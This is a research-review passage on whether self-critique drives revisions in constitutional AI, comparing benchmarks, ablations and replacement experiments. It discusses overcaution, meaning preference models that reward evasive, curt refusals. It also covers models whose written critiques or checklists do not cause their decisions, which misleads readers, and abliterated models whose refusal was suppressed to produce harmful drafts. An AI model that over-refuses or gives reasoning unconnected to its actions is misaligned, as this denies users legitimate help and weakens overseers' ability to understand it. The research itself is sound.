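A low rate of repair can mean that the model doesn't know what is wrong or that it can't fix it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these two explanations with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives a specific counterexample. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

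The researchers tested 34 models. In self-refinement, the model receives only an instruction to improve its answer if there is room for improvement. In guided refinement, it also receives the items its last answer failed, in the form "The response should ...". The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. The fifth answer comes after four revisions.

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, self-refinement | Second answer, guided | Fifth answer, guided |
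|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Even the strongest models hardly improved without guidance. With guidance, most of the large models improved greatly, but the small Llama model still failed on most problems.

An answer must satisfy every item to pass, so these figures don't directly measure how much of the feedback a model acted on, but the item scores allow an estimate. Claude Opus 4.1's first answers failed 35.5 per cent of the items on average, and its second answers, after guidance, failed 3.4 per cent. Net of any new faults it introduced, it therefore repaired about nine in ten of the faults it was told about. By the same calculation, GPT-5 repaired little more than a third. Lee and colleagues capped outputs at 10,000 tokens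 and acknowledge that such settings can affect the results, so GPT-5's figure may reflect the cap more than how it uses feedback.

In a half-guided condition, the researchers gave models only half of the checklist items as feedback. The models carried out those items accurately but struggled with the faults left out of the feedback. This is good evidence that feedback does more than prompt a model to take more care, because extra care should have helped with both halves.

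In another condition, the model received the whole checklist but wasn't told which items its answer had failed. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5 to 70.7 per cent, close to the 76.4 per cent it reached with guidance. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.7 to 45.0 per cent, slightly more than with guidance. The checklist alone was nearly as useful as guidance for the first revision, but by the fifth answer guidance was about 20 points ahead for both models.

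Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but often fail to identify what needs fixing. If the same is true of constitutional AI, the critique is the weaker step, and revisions will mostly fix the faults the critique finds. This fits Chacón Menke and Tan's observation that revisions often stayed harmful because the model had not noticed the harm. Some evidence also suggests that models are particularly bad at finding faults in their own work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which models corrected an error in a user's text but missed the identical error in their own output.

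However, besides pointing out faults, the checklists can give away part of the solution, because the researchers derived most of them from reference answers. A model that left out a legal rule because it didn't know the rule can add it once it appears in the checklist. The improvement therefore comes from both better fault-finding and extra knowledge. A constitutional principle provides little of that knowledge, since a request to remove anything harmful doesn't identify what is harmful about the draft.

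The checklist condition resembles constitutional AI, in which the revision request usually gives the model the criterion even if the critique is useless. If a criterion alone is nearly as effective as a list of faults, a critique may add little to the first revision. The analogy is imperfect because the checklist items are far more specific than most of the sixteen principles. About a third of the benchmark's problems are also in mathematics, and it mostly avoids sensitive social topics.

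### When models fail to use good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the revision step. The researchers gave models nine kinds of question with a single right answer, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer and any worked solution, and had it write feedback on the mistake. They masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The model then tried again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view, up to ten times.

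Better feedback helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with this feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy that using all the good feedback would have given them. The best fell 15 to 25 per cent short on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent short on GPQA, the science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the shortfall there is roughly five to eight questions.

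The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong on the last attempt. It attributed 62.8 to 100 per cent of these errors, depending on the task and the version, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of a sample of its labels. The error percentages cover only questions that the models got wrong on every attempt, so they do not mean that models ignore most good feedback. Very few such questions remained on GPQA.

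The label "feedback resistance" also covers more than one kind of failure. A model might accept that it made an error in the third step, redo the step and make a different error. This probably explains some of the results for an artificial form of multiplication with base-16 rules, where no model got more than 20 per cent right. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of real resistance, because models could solve them by working through the options, yet often kept returning to one or two choices after learning they were wrong.

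Jiang and colleagues could not explain the resistance. It did not depend on how confident the model was in its first answer, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the solution needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding those the model had already tried helped, but did not close the gap.

The conflict with *RefineBench* is smaller than it looks. In guided refinement, the feedback often states what the answer should contain, and the model can meet an item by adding that content. *Feedback Friction* hid the final answer, so the model had to work it out, and one further mistake made the whole answer wrong. The contrast therefore partly reflects whether the task allows free-form answers or has a single right answer, and partly whether the feedback supplies the missing content or only points towards it. The low uptake that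 Yang and colleagues found in their reviewer pipeline was also in mathematics.

Harmlessness revisions are closer to the free-form case. Once a critique has identified an insult or a dangerous instruction, removing it requires no calculation, and refusing is easier still. But the requested revision may conflict with the model's earlier training. The model in the 2022 experiments had been trained only to be helpful, and following a critique of a harmful draft often means helping less.

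### Uptake in newer models

One example in *Seq@K* shows such a conflict. GPT-5.2 plays an adviser on side jobs and is instructed to decline questions on other topics. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answers, then is told it should have declined. In each new attempt, it keeps arguing that painting still matters and changes only the side job it recommends, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions. It fails all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, adds the refusal on its third attempt and passes on its fourth. This example is a closer parallel to harmlessness than most feedback experiments because the model answered when it should have refused, but it is one case that the researchers picked out.

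For a broader estimate, *Seq@K* used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions by a range of models. Claude split each piece of feedback into requests, set aside invalid ones and checked the revision against the rest. It found that 44 per cent of the revisions addressed all of the valid feedback, 34 per cent addressed some and 22 per cent addressed none. A second model chose the same category 80 per cent of the time. The figures somewhat overstate how often revisions act on feedback, because a request that the previous attempt had already met counts as addressed if the revision still meets it.

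In other recent work, models also corrected only some of the faults pointed out to them. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, models received detailed feedback on each violation. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models revised the relevant file for 76 per cent of the criteria on which they had lost marks. When they did, the score rose in 47 per cent of cases and fell in 6 per cent. Counting any change to the right part of an answer as acting on the feedback would therefore overstate how often the model fixed the fault.

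*Seq@K* also varied whether the critic knew the grading criteria, using tasks that require specialised knowledge. When the critic didn't know them, the models eventually repaired 36.8 per cent of the requirements they had first failed, about the same as the 36.5 per cent they repaired by starting afresh each time with no feedback. When the critic knew the criteria, they repaired 73.8 per cent. In constitutional AI the critic knows the principle, but so does the model when it writes the revision, so the critique has less new information to add than the informed critiques in *Seq@K* did.

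A revision can carry out a request and still make other parts of the text worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It measured the share of requests that a revision fully carried out, and also a "break rate". Of the criteria that the previous report had at least partly met, the break rate is the share on which the new report scored lower. When the feedback asked for one missing piece of content, the agents supplied it 90 to 94 per cent of the time, but the break rate was 24 to 39 per cent. Some damage seems to come with any rewriting, because agents told only to reflect and revise had break rates of 9 to 21 per cent.

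A long report contains more that a revision can damage than a short chat answer does, so these rates probably don't apply to chat answers. But the same kind of damage occurs in harmlessness revisions. In the fourth round of the shoplifting transcript, the revision dropped the advice against theft. A break rate would have counted that loss, which uptake doesn't measure.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make a comparison similar to Scheurer and colleagues' with newer models. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and made four faulty versions per prompt, each with a different kind of fault, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They then asked models to improve these versions with and without feedback about the fault. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the faults with feedback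 and 86.3 per cent without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without.

So a strong model can fix most such faults without anyone pointing them out, and even if it fixed nearly all of them after feedback, that would be weak evidence that it had used the feedback. The gap was wider with real complaints from users, at 89 against 70 per cent for Gemini and 53 against 26 per cent for Qwen. Those figures are less reliable, because human annotators often disagreed with the model that judged whether a revision had resolved the complaint. Studies of other tasks also find some improvements that don't depend on the feedback or on the draft's particular faults. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) attributes just under half of the corrections in its experiments to feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes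 a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency and style, and improved fidelity to the original less consistently.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback in 37.8 per cent of pairs and those made with feedback in 27.2 per cent, with the rest tied. They then looked only at pairs where the revision made with feedback had fixed a planted fault and the other had not. The judge chose the correct revision in only 54.6 per cent of these pairs, though it did so in 80.9 per cent of Qwen's.

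This is a reason for caution in using overall preference, such as the harmlessness scores in the 2022 paper, to measure whether revisions follow critiques. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on comparisons of harmlessness, so it may detect a harmful sentence more reliably than a general judge detects a factual error. But it scored the revisions without access to the critiques, and two revisions with similar scores could still differ in whether they fixed the fault described in the critique.

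## What changes when the critique step is removed?

To test whether the supervised stage needs critiques, Bai and colleagues had models revise answers with and without writing a critique first, then compared the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques helped small models and made little or no difference to large ones. This doesn't show that large models apply the principle without a critique, because the experiment kept the principle in both conditions and didn't measure whether the revisions followed it.

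### The 2022 comparison

Bai and colleagues ran the comparison on models of several sizes and scored all the revisions with the same harmlessness preference model.

The constitutional AI paper describes the result differently in three places. According to the introduction, "generating critiques improves harmlessness compared to simply generating revisions directly", with no mention of model size. The graph's caption limits the clear advantage to smaller models and adds that larger ones perform similarly, "though critiques are always slightly better". According to the main text, critiques make no noticeable difference for large models.

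All three can be true if the critiqued revisions scored higher at every size, but by a margin too small to matter in the large models. The introduction is still misleading on its own, because the paper's main results come from large models. Bai and colleagues don't state the margins in their discussion, so it is hard to know how small a difference "slightly" describes. If the margin were 0.1 points, for instance, the preference model would predict that people prefer the critiqued revision 52.5 per cent of the time. Higher scores at every size are some evidence of a real advantage, since without one the direct revisions should sometimes score higher by chance, but they are weak evidence if there were only a few sizes.

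Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for the rest of the paper because they hoped this would increase transparency and help detect subtle harms, but the paper doesn't establish either benefit. The null result for large models also weakens the case for transparency, because a critique explains a revision poorly if the model would have written the same revision without it. Similar average scores don't prove that it would have, but they remove one reason to doubt it. The experiment has little bearing on subtle harms, since most of the harms that red-team prompts provoke are probably not subtle.

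Elsewhere in the same paper, Bai and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two answers, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning significantly improved accuracy for the larger models, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for critiques. One possible explanation is that a model choosing between A and B without written reasoning has to make its whole judgement before producing a single letter, whereas a revision is long enough for a capable model to work out what is wrong as it writes. A small model may need the extra step in both tasks but be too weak to benefit from it in the harder one, choosing between answers.

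The 2022 paper also compares models trained with and without chain-of-thought feedback. The one trained with it seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The paper doesn't compare models trained with and without critiques, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on direct revisions would have behaved differently from SL-CAI.

### What the scores leave open

In the wifi example, the revision request contains seven adjectives that make up nearly all of the principle, so a model that revises without a critique still reads them. The comparison therefore shows what a critique adds when the model already has the principle, a much narrower question than whether critiques convey the principle to the revision.

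Skipping the critique also removes the request for it. Small models may have gained from the critique's diagnosis of the draft, or simply from having the list of faults in the prompt twice. Small models gained the most, but the OpenAI research on self-critique found that larger models write more helpful critiques. If the gain came from the quality of the diagnosis, one might expect larger models to gain more, so the repeated list deserves attention as an explanation. A simple control would keep the critique request and replace the critique with a fixed sentence, such as "The response could be improved in this respect."

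Skipping the critique removes part of a few principles, such as those that mention sexism or baiting only in the critique request. Comparing revisions made with and without a critique for each principle would have been informative, but Bai and colleagues report only overall scores.

The scores also measure general harmlessness, not whether a revision follows the principle drawn for it. Suppose a user wants to humiliate a sister who gave away a secret, and the principle is to respond as a sensitive friend or therapist would. A direct revision declines to help with revenge, while a critiqued revision also acknowledges that the user feels betrayed and suggests telling the sister so. Both are harmless and might score about the same, though only the critiqued revision follows the principle.

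The curt refusal might even score higher. In their earlier work, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, so evasive answers probably won many comparisons. They suspect that this data trained their preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness combined to reward evasiveness. The harmlessness model may well reward it too. For the 2022 tests of finished models, they told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain their objections, but they did not have crowdworkers compare critiqued and direct revisions.

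Small score gaps are also hard to interpret because the scores become less reliable at the high end, where good revisions are most likely to fall. A gap of 0.1 in that range could correspond to a clear human preference or to none.

A small gain can also mean that there was little room for improvement. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues ran their full loop of evaluation, critique and revision on three sizes of GPT-4.1. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they conformed to a constitution.

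| Model | Before | After | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.854 | 4.927 | 0.073 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.554 | 4.652 | 0.098 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 4.096 | 4.606 | 0.510 | 56% |

The smallest model gained seven times as much as the largest, but the largest started so close to the maximum that it could hardly have gained more than 0.15. Both achieved about the same share of their possible gain (the last column, calculated from the others). These figures cover the whole loop, so they don't show the effect of critiques alone, and preference model scores have no fixed maximum. Still, an answer about wifi can only be so harmless, and large models may reach that limit with or without a critique.

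Averages can also hide rare failures. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the average in the table rose by only a tenth of a point, but the share of scores low enough to count as violations fell from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent. If critiques mainly prevent rare, very bad revisions, an average harmlessness score could miss most of their benefit. Counting the revisions that score below some threshold with and without critiques would test this.

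### Separating the two routes

The principle can affect the revision through the critique or through the revision request. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test four conditions: with and without a critique, each with and without the principle in the revision request. The 2022 experiment tested only the two in which the request includes the principle.

Let S(c, p) be the percentage of revisions that satisfy the drawn principle, as judged by graders who know the principle but not the condition. The variable c is 1 if the model writes a critique and 0 if it doesn't, and p is 1 if the revision request names the principle and 0 if it only says to rewrite the answer. The table gives invented results for three models.

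| | S(1,1): critique, principle named | S(0,1): no critique, principle named | S(1,0): critique, principle not named | S(0,0): no critique, principle not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 82 | 80 | 42 | 40 |
| Model C | 82 | 80 | 79 | 78 |

The models have identical scores in the first two columns. Removing the critique lowers each model's score by S(1,1) − S(0,1) = 2 points, so an experiment with only these conditions would suggest that critiques have little effect on any of the models.

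The other columns show how the models differ. When the request doesn't name the principle, Model A's critiques raise the score by S(1,0) − S(0,0) = 30 points. These critiques convey most of the principle on their own, and removing them has little effect only because the revision request also conveys it. Model B's critiques add 2 points whether or not the request names the principle, so almost all of the principle's influence comes through the request. Model C satisfies the principle 78 per cent of the time when merely told to rewrite its answer. Neither the critiques nor naming the principle in the request can add much, perhaps because the model does what the principle requires by default.

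The 2022 result for large models is compatible with all three patterns. Model C's pattern would be especially likely if the graders measured general harmlessness instead of how well the revision followed the principle drawn, since a model might make a harmful answer safer whenever it gets a second try.

The experiment has to remove both the principle in the revision request and the whole critique request, which would otherwise stay in the context. The worked examples also need changing, because most of them demonstrate how to remove harm. Reliably detecting a difference between 40 and 70 per cent would take about 40 revisions per condition, while a difference between 80 and 82 per cent would take about 6,000. Anthropic had enough red-team prompts for either.

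Even a result like Model A's would leave it unclear whether the critique works as a diagnosis of the draft or as a reminder of the principle, since critiques tend to repeat the principle's words. To tell which, an experiment would have to change what the critique says, not just remove it.

The revision prompt in *Beyond Preferences* contains the critique but not the principle, so its loop comes close to the condition with a critique and an unnamed principle. But the principle may still reach the revision step, because the critique includes a rationale as well as the list of required changes, and the model can restate the principle in that rationale.

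The instruction to refuse unsafe requests makes this test less clean, as does the prompt for the first draft, which asks for the model's "best safe answer". Principles about style would make a better test, because refusing doesn't help satisfy them. One of the two constitutions that Bell and colleagues compare calls for detailed, well-explained answers, but their revision prompt says to keep the answer short and clear. If revisions under that principle were still longer than revisions under other principles, the critique would probably be the reason.

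Bell and colleagues used the critique and revision loop to compare constitutions, and they had no condition without critiques. Their finished models can't show what removing the critiques would change, because after the supervised stage the researchers also trained them on choices made by GPT-4.1 Mini, which was given the principles directly.

### Removing feedback in other tasks

The best-known ablation of this kind outside constitutional AI is in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which tested its method of repeated feedback and revision under three conditions. In the first, the full method, the feedback was specific and suggested an action, such as avoiding repeated calculations in a loop. In the second, the feedback was generic and only named a goal, such as making the code more efficient. In the third, the model could keep revising but received no feedback.

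The comparison covered three tasks, using ChatGPT for the first two and GPT-3.5 for the third. The score for code is the percentage of programs the model sped up. For the other two tasks, the score reflects how often a judge preferred the output.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
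| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that specific, actionable feedback is important. The table supports this most clearly for sentiment reversal. For code and acronyms, specific feedback beat generic feedback by only 1.5 and 2.4 points, and the table gives no margins of error.

A revision request in constitutional AI works much like generic feedback, because it names the quality to improve without saying where the draft falls short. Removing the critique is therefore more like going from the first column to the second than from the first to the third. In two of the three tasks, scores fall less between the first and second columns than between the second and third. Going from generic feedback to none lowers the score by 31.2 points in sentiment reversal and 6 points for acronyms. Naming the goal seems to help more than diagnosing the draft, as one would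 expect if large models can revise well from the revision request alone.

The zero for sentiment reversal probably means that, without feedback, nothing in the revision prompt made clear that the text still had the wrong sentiment. If so, the result shows only that a model needs to be told the goal.

In code optimisation, ChatGPT sped up 23.9 per cent of programs at the first attempt. Revising without feedback raised that figure by 0.9 points, while the full method raised it by 3.6, so a second attempt alone accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. A later paper, *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025), reviews earlier work and finds little evidence that prompting alone makes self-improvement reliable. It notes that success often depends on access to the right answer or other external supervision.

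An ablation may find no effect because the critiques are redundant, as for Model A above, or because they are bad. *Self-Refine* illustrates the second case. In mathematics, the full method improved ChatGPT's accuracy only from 74.8 to 75.0 per cent, because for 94 per cent of problems the model's feedback was that everything looked good. Removing such feedback would barely change accuracy. Better feedback can still help in mathematics, since the gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

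Evidence from more recent systems is mixed. *ADE* (2026) describes a method for improving training data over several rounds, with separate critics for qualities such as emotional support and the values an answer expresses. Replacing these specialised critics with general critiques lowered the first-round win rate from 75 to 54 per cent. By the fourth round the gap had narrowed, to 76 per cent with the specialised critics and 65 without them. The effect is much larger than in the 2022 constitutional experiment. But the ablation removes the focus on particular qualities as well as the detailed criticism, so it resembles removing the principle at least as much as removing the critique.

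*Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) comes closer to varying the principle alone. In its qualitative analysis task, GPT-5 assigns descriptive codes to pieces of text. In the main conditions, a second agent refined the codes from a stated perspective, such as a theoretical or an applied one. The ablation removed the perspective but kept the prompt structure and the extra pass. On one dataset, the match rate was 23.6 per cent before refinement, 32.3 per cent after refinement with no perspective, and 44.4 or 46.9 per cent with one. On another, the rates were 47.4, 59.0, and 65.5 or 64.2 per cent. The extra pass contributed more than the perspective on the second dataset and less on the first, which is a good reason not to assume that their relative contributions are fixed.

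Removing only part of the critique can also make the output worse. *Enhancing Recommendation Explanations through User-Centric Refinement* (2025) describes a system that writes explanations of product recommendations and refines them using two kinds of reflection, one on strategy and one on content. Removing either kind lowered the quality of the explanations, and removing both lowered it most. Removing the reflections on content, which evaluate the explanation itself, lowered quality more than removing those on strategy.

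An ablation is informative only if the component it removes could have changed the output. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for answering legal questions in which a critic can approve an answer or send it back for rewriting. The paper does not report an ablation of the critic because in about 98 per cent of runs the system returned the first draft without using the critic's verdict. Any difference in accuracy would have reflected random sampling. In constitutional AI, the model always has the critique when it revises, so the critique can affect any revision. But by the third or fourth round, most drafts are already harmless, and revision has little harm left to remove, with or without a critique. Pooling scores from all the rounds would therefore make critiques look less useful than they are in the first round.

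### An ablation in eight languages

*Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024) later reached the opposite conclusion about a fairly small model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo. It applied the method in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. It also compared models trained on critiqued revisions with models trained on revisions made without a critique, the comparison missing from the 2022 paper.

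The 7,000 red-team prompts came with labels for the kind of harm each one invites. Bevan inserted these labels into versions of Anthropic's sixteen principles. The critique request asked for ways the answer contained the labelled harm, and the revision request asked the model to remove all content mentioning that harm. A translation model translated both requests into the prompt's language.

"Revision-only" describes how Bevan produced the training data, not how the models trained on it. In both versions, a base model learned first from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers, with safety data making up 15 per cent of each mixture. pbevan11's model card for *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-MCAI-SFT-revision-only* lists a separate revision-only dataset, but the learning rate, batch size and random seed match those on the card for *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-MCAI-SFT-3Epochs*, the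 version with critiques.

GPT-4o then judged the models' answers to 600 held-out prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline with no safety data | 31% |
| Trained on critiqued revisions | 25% |
| Trained on direct revisions | 14% |
| Mistral's own safety-trained version | 25% |

Leaving out the critiques nearly halved the rate of harmful answers. With 600 prompts, the 11-point gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. But Bevan trained only one model of each kind, and another training run might have given a different gap. In Filipino, the model trained on critiqued revisions was more harmful than the baseline, and only revision without critiques reduced harm.

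Bevan notes that the result conflicts with the 2022 finding that critiques help small models, and suspects a problem with the data. When asked for a revision, the model often added commentary such as "Sure, here's the revised response", despite worked examples meant to prevent it. This was much more common in the data made with critiques, for unknown reasons. If that explains the result, the critiques did harm by adding commentary to the revisions, which has little to do with whether they applied the principle.

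The labels could also explain why critiques didn't help, though not why they made results worse. In this project, the revision request named the harm that the particular prompt was likely to provoke, so the critique had less to add than in 2022, when the model had to find the harm itself under a randomly drawn principle.

Bad critiques could explain that. To get harmful drafts, Bevan generated the data with an abliterated model, whose ability to refuse had been suppressed. Chacón Menke and Tan used the same technique on their small models and found that some critiques suggested improvements that could make harmful answers more dangerous. A revision based on such a critique may well be worse than one written without a critique. Chacón Menke and Tan also found that the abliterated Qwen model almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was morally wrong, yet could still identify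 harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. A model like this might write a poor critique but still respond well to a plain instruction to remove the harm.

The two experiments also measured different things. Bai and colleagues scored the revisions, while Bevan tested models trained on revisions. A model trained on thousands of revisions can learn to repeat a flaw that barely affects the score of each one. Neither experiment measured whether responses followed the principle. Bevan also hadn't yet tested helpfulness, so some of the revision-only model's advantage may have come from refusing more often.

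Other replications do not show what the critique step contributes, because they compare the complete loop with no loop. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 per cent, but the study did not include a version without critiques. Many of the final revisions contained repeated emojis, and the trained model ended some answers by repeating the same closing sentences. Bevan's data was messier with critiques, so a revision-only version could have shown whether critiques contributed to these faults too. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses four rounds of constitutional critique and revision as a baseline for a variant based on legal norms. The baseline reduced vulnerability by at least 42 percentage points under both of the LLM judges used, but this is also the effect of the whole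 loop.

In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues call it crucial that the critique comes before the revision, so that the model can use the critique to write the revision rather than to justify it afterwards. They don't test this by reversing the order or leaving the critique out. No replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a condition without the critique, although one could easily go unnoticed in an appendix or a model card. The experiment would be inexpensive. Chacón Menke and Tan, for example, could run it on their 90 prompts by deleting the critique, and the words that refer to it, from their revision prompt.

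## If the critique were different, would the revision be different?

Removing the critique shows whether revisions get worse without one, but not whether the model uses a critique's content, which the case for keeping critiques depends on. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that supervising AI with AI means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making", and they hoped that written reasoning would keep the decisions legible. If the model would write the same revision under any critique, reading the critique reveals little about why the model wrote that revision.

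### The argument for transparency

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The critique identifies a fault in the draft.
2. The model changes the draft because the critique identifies that fault.
3. Therefore, anyone who reads the critique learns why the model changed the draft.

A mistaken critique can still cause a revision, such as the deletion of a harmless sentence. In the 2022 shoplifting transcript, the model wrote a critique calling talk of illegality too intense for young children, then deleted that talk. Both the critique and the deletion were odd, which suggests that the critique led to the deletion. But the revision request for the principle about children also mentions them, so it could have prompted the deletion on its own.

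A defender of critiques might argue that they are informative even if they don't cause the revisions. Perhaps the model recognises the fault internally, and this recognition produces both the critique and the revision. The critique would then be evidence of what led to the revision. This is possible, but only if critiques accurately describe what the model has recognised. The 2022 critiques were often wrong about drafts that the model went on to improve, which makes them doubtful evidence.

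Deleting the critique cannot test whether the revision depends on it. Suppose a café owner asks for a job advert, and the draft asks for "a pretty girl for the counter" and promises cash wages that the tax office won't hear about. The model criticizes the draft as sexist, then changes the wording to "a friendly person" but keeps the cash wages. Researchers then delete the critique, and the model still removes the sexism. The model may have been ignoring the critique all along, or it may follow critiques closely but come up with the same objection by itself when it has none.

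Replacing the critique distinguishes these explanations. If the new critique is about tax evasion, a model that ignores critiques will still remove only the sexism, while a model that follows them will remove the cash wages. Conversely, if having any critique prompts a model to make bigger changes, deleting the critique will make the revisions worse but replacing it will make no difference. The 2022 finding that large models revise about as well without critiques is therefore compatible with their revisions depending heavily on what a critique says, or not at all.

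### Feedback on the wrong conversation

*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early replacement experiment with models from 2023. The models had to spot lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. GPT-3 was given 102 conversations from one game, 915 messages in all, plus the state of the board and the players' orders. It listed the messages it judged to be lies. GPT-4 wrote feedback on each list without access to the right answers, then revised the lists in five separate runs.

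The researchers scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of accusations that were correct. The lists revised with feedback scored about 0.30, while those GPT-4 made from scratch scored about 0.22 (both figures follow from the percentage gains in the paper). The players who had received the messages scored 0.25.

Replacing the feedback with the words "No feedback." lowered the score significantly, to roughly the level of GPT-3's original lists. Shuffling the feedback, so that each conversation came with comments written about another conversation, also lowered it significantly. GPT-4's revisions therefore depended on the content of the feedback.

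It is less clear whether the wrong feedback misled GPT-4. In one conversation, GPT-4's feedback was that message 0 might be a lie, because France had described a German fleet movement that didn't match Germany's orders. If this feedback were attached to another conversation, it would still single out message 0, for no good reason. But the revision prompt told GPT-4 that it could reject feedback it disagreed with. If GPT-4 rejected the wrong feedback, it would have lost the benefit of good feedback without being misled. Counting how often GPT-4's revisions newly accused the messages singled out in the shuffled feedback would show whether it followed the wrong feedback or rejected it.

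This closely parallels constitutional AI in one respect, because the critic and the reviser were the same model with the same information. The gain therefore did not come from a better-informed critic. But lies in Diplomacy are hard to spot, and GPT-4 had little besides the critique to guide its revisions. Harm in a draft is often obvious, so a model needs a critique less.

### Editing the model's own checklist

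Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited text that the model would normally write for itself. They chose four tasks in which a model first produces a structure, such as a checklist, and then makes a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the total weight of the true items. Flipping an item implies exactly one new grade, so the researchers could check whether the model's decision followed the edit. They corrected some structures that the model had got wrong and put errors into others that were correct.

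The paper reports tests of 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table uses the paper's results to show the percentage of decisions that followed from the structure, averaged across the models.

| Task | What the researchers edited | Follows the model's own version | Follows the edited version | Follows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric items | 63 | 58 | 46 |
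| Checking claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking statements against a table | A query on the table | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of a variable | 46 | 30 | 23 |

On three of the tasks, models followed the edited version less often than their own. The exception was checking statements against a table, which is weak evidence of reliance because there are only two possible verdicts, so guessing would be right about half the time. Somov and colleagues conclude that these structures act as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

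In chemistry grading, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, followed the rubric 83 per cent of the time, whether the rubric was its own or an edited one. In predicting program output, it followed its own working 74 per cent of the time but the edited working only 17 per cent of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models can calculate the output directly from the program, whereas the grade is hard to reach without the rubric. Constitutional revision resembles the programming task because the model can see the draft and the revision request, so it may not need the critique.

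A model is sometimes right to ignore an edit. When researchers falsify a correct checklist, a model that goes back to the original evidence gets the right answer. Its judgement is sound, but its reasoning isn't transparent, because a person who reads the checklist would be misinformed about how the model reached its decision.

The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. If this holds for critiques, a bad critique could spoil a good draft more easily than a good critique could repair a bad one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could correct errors only where the model had made them, and those cases were probably harder.

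Much of the gap disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a software tool that worked out the decision. In most of these tests, the rate of following both versions of the checklist was within three points of the rate of following the model's own version. Somov and colleagues infer that the models had often struggled with the calculation. But handing over a checklist is mostly copying, so this doesn't show that a model would base its own judgement on one. There is also no equivalent tool that can turn a critique into a revision.

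Telling the model that the edited structure took priority did not reliably help either. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B followed both versions rose from 52 to 63 per cent in chemistry grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent in claim checking. Telling the model to use only the critique, as the revision prompt in *Beyond Preferences* does, may therefore not be enough.

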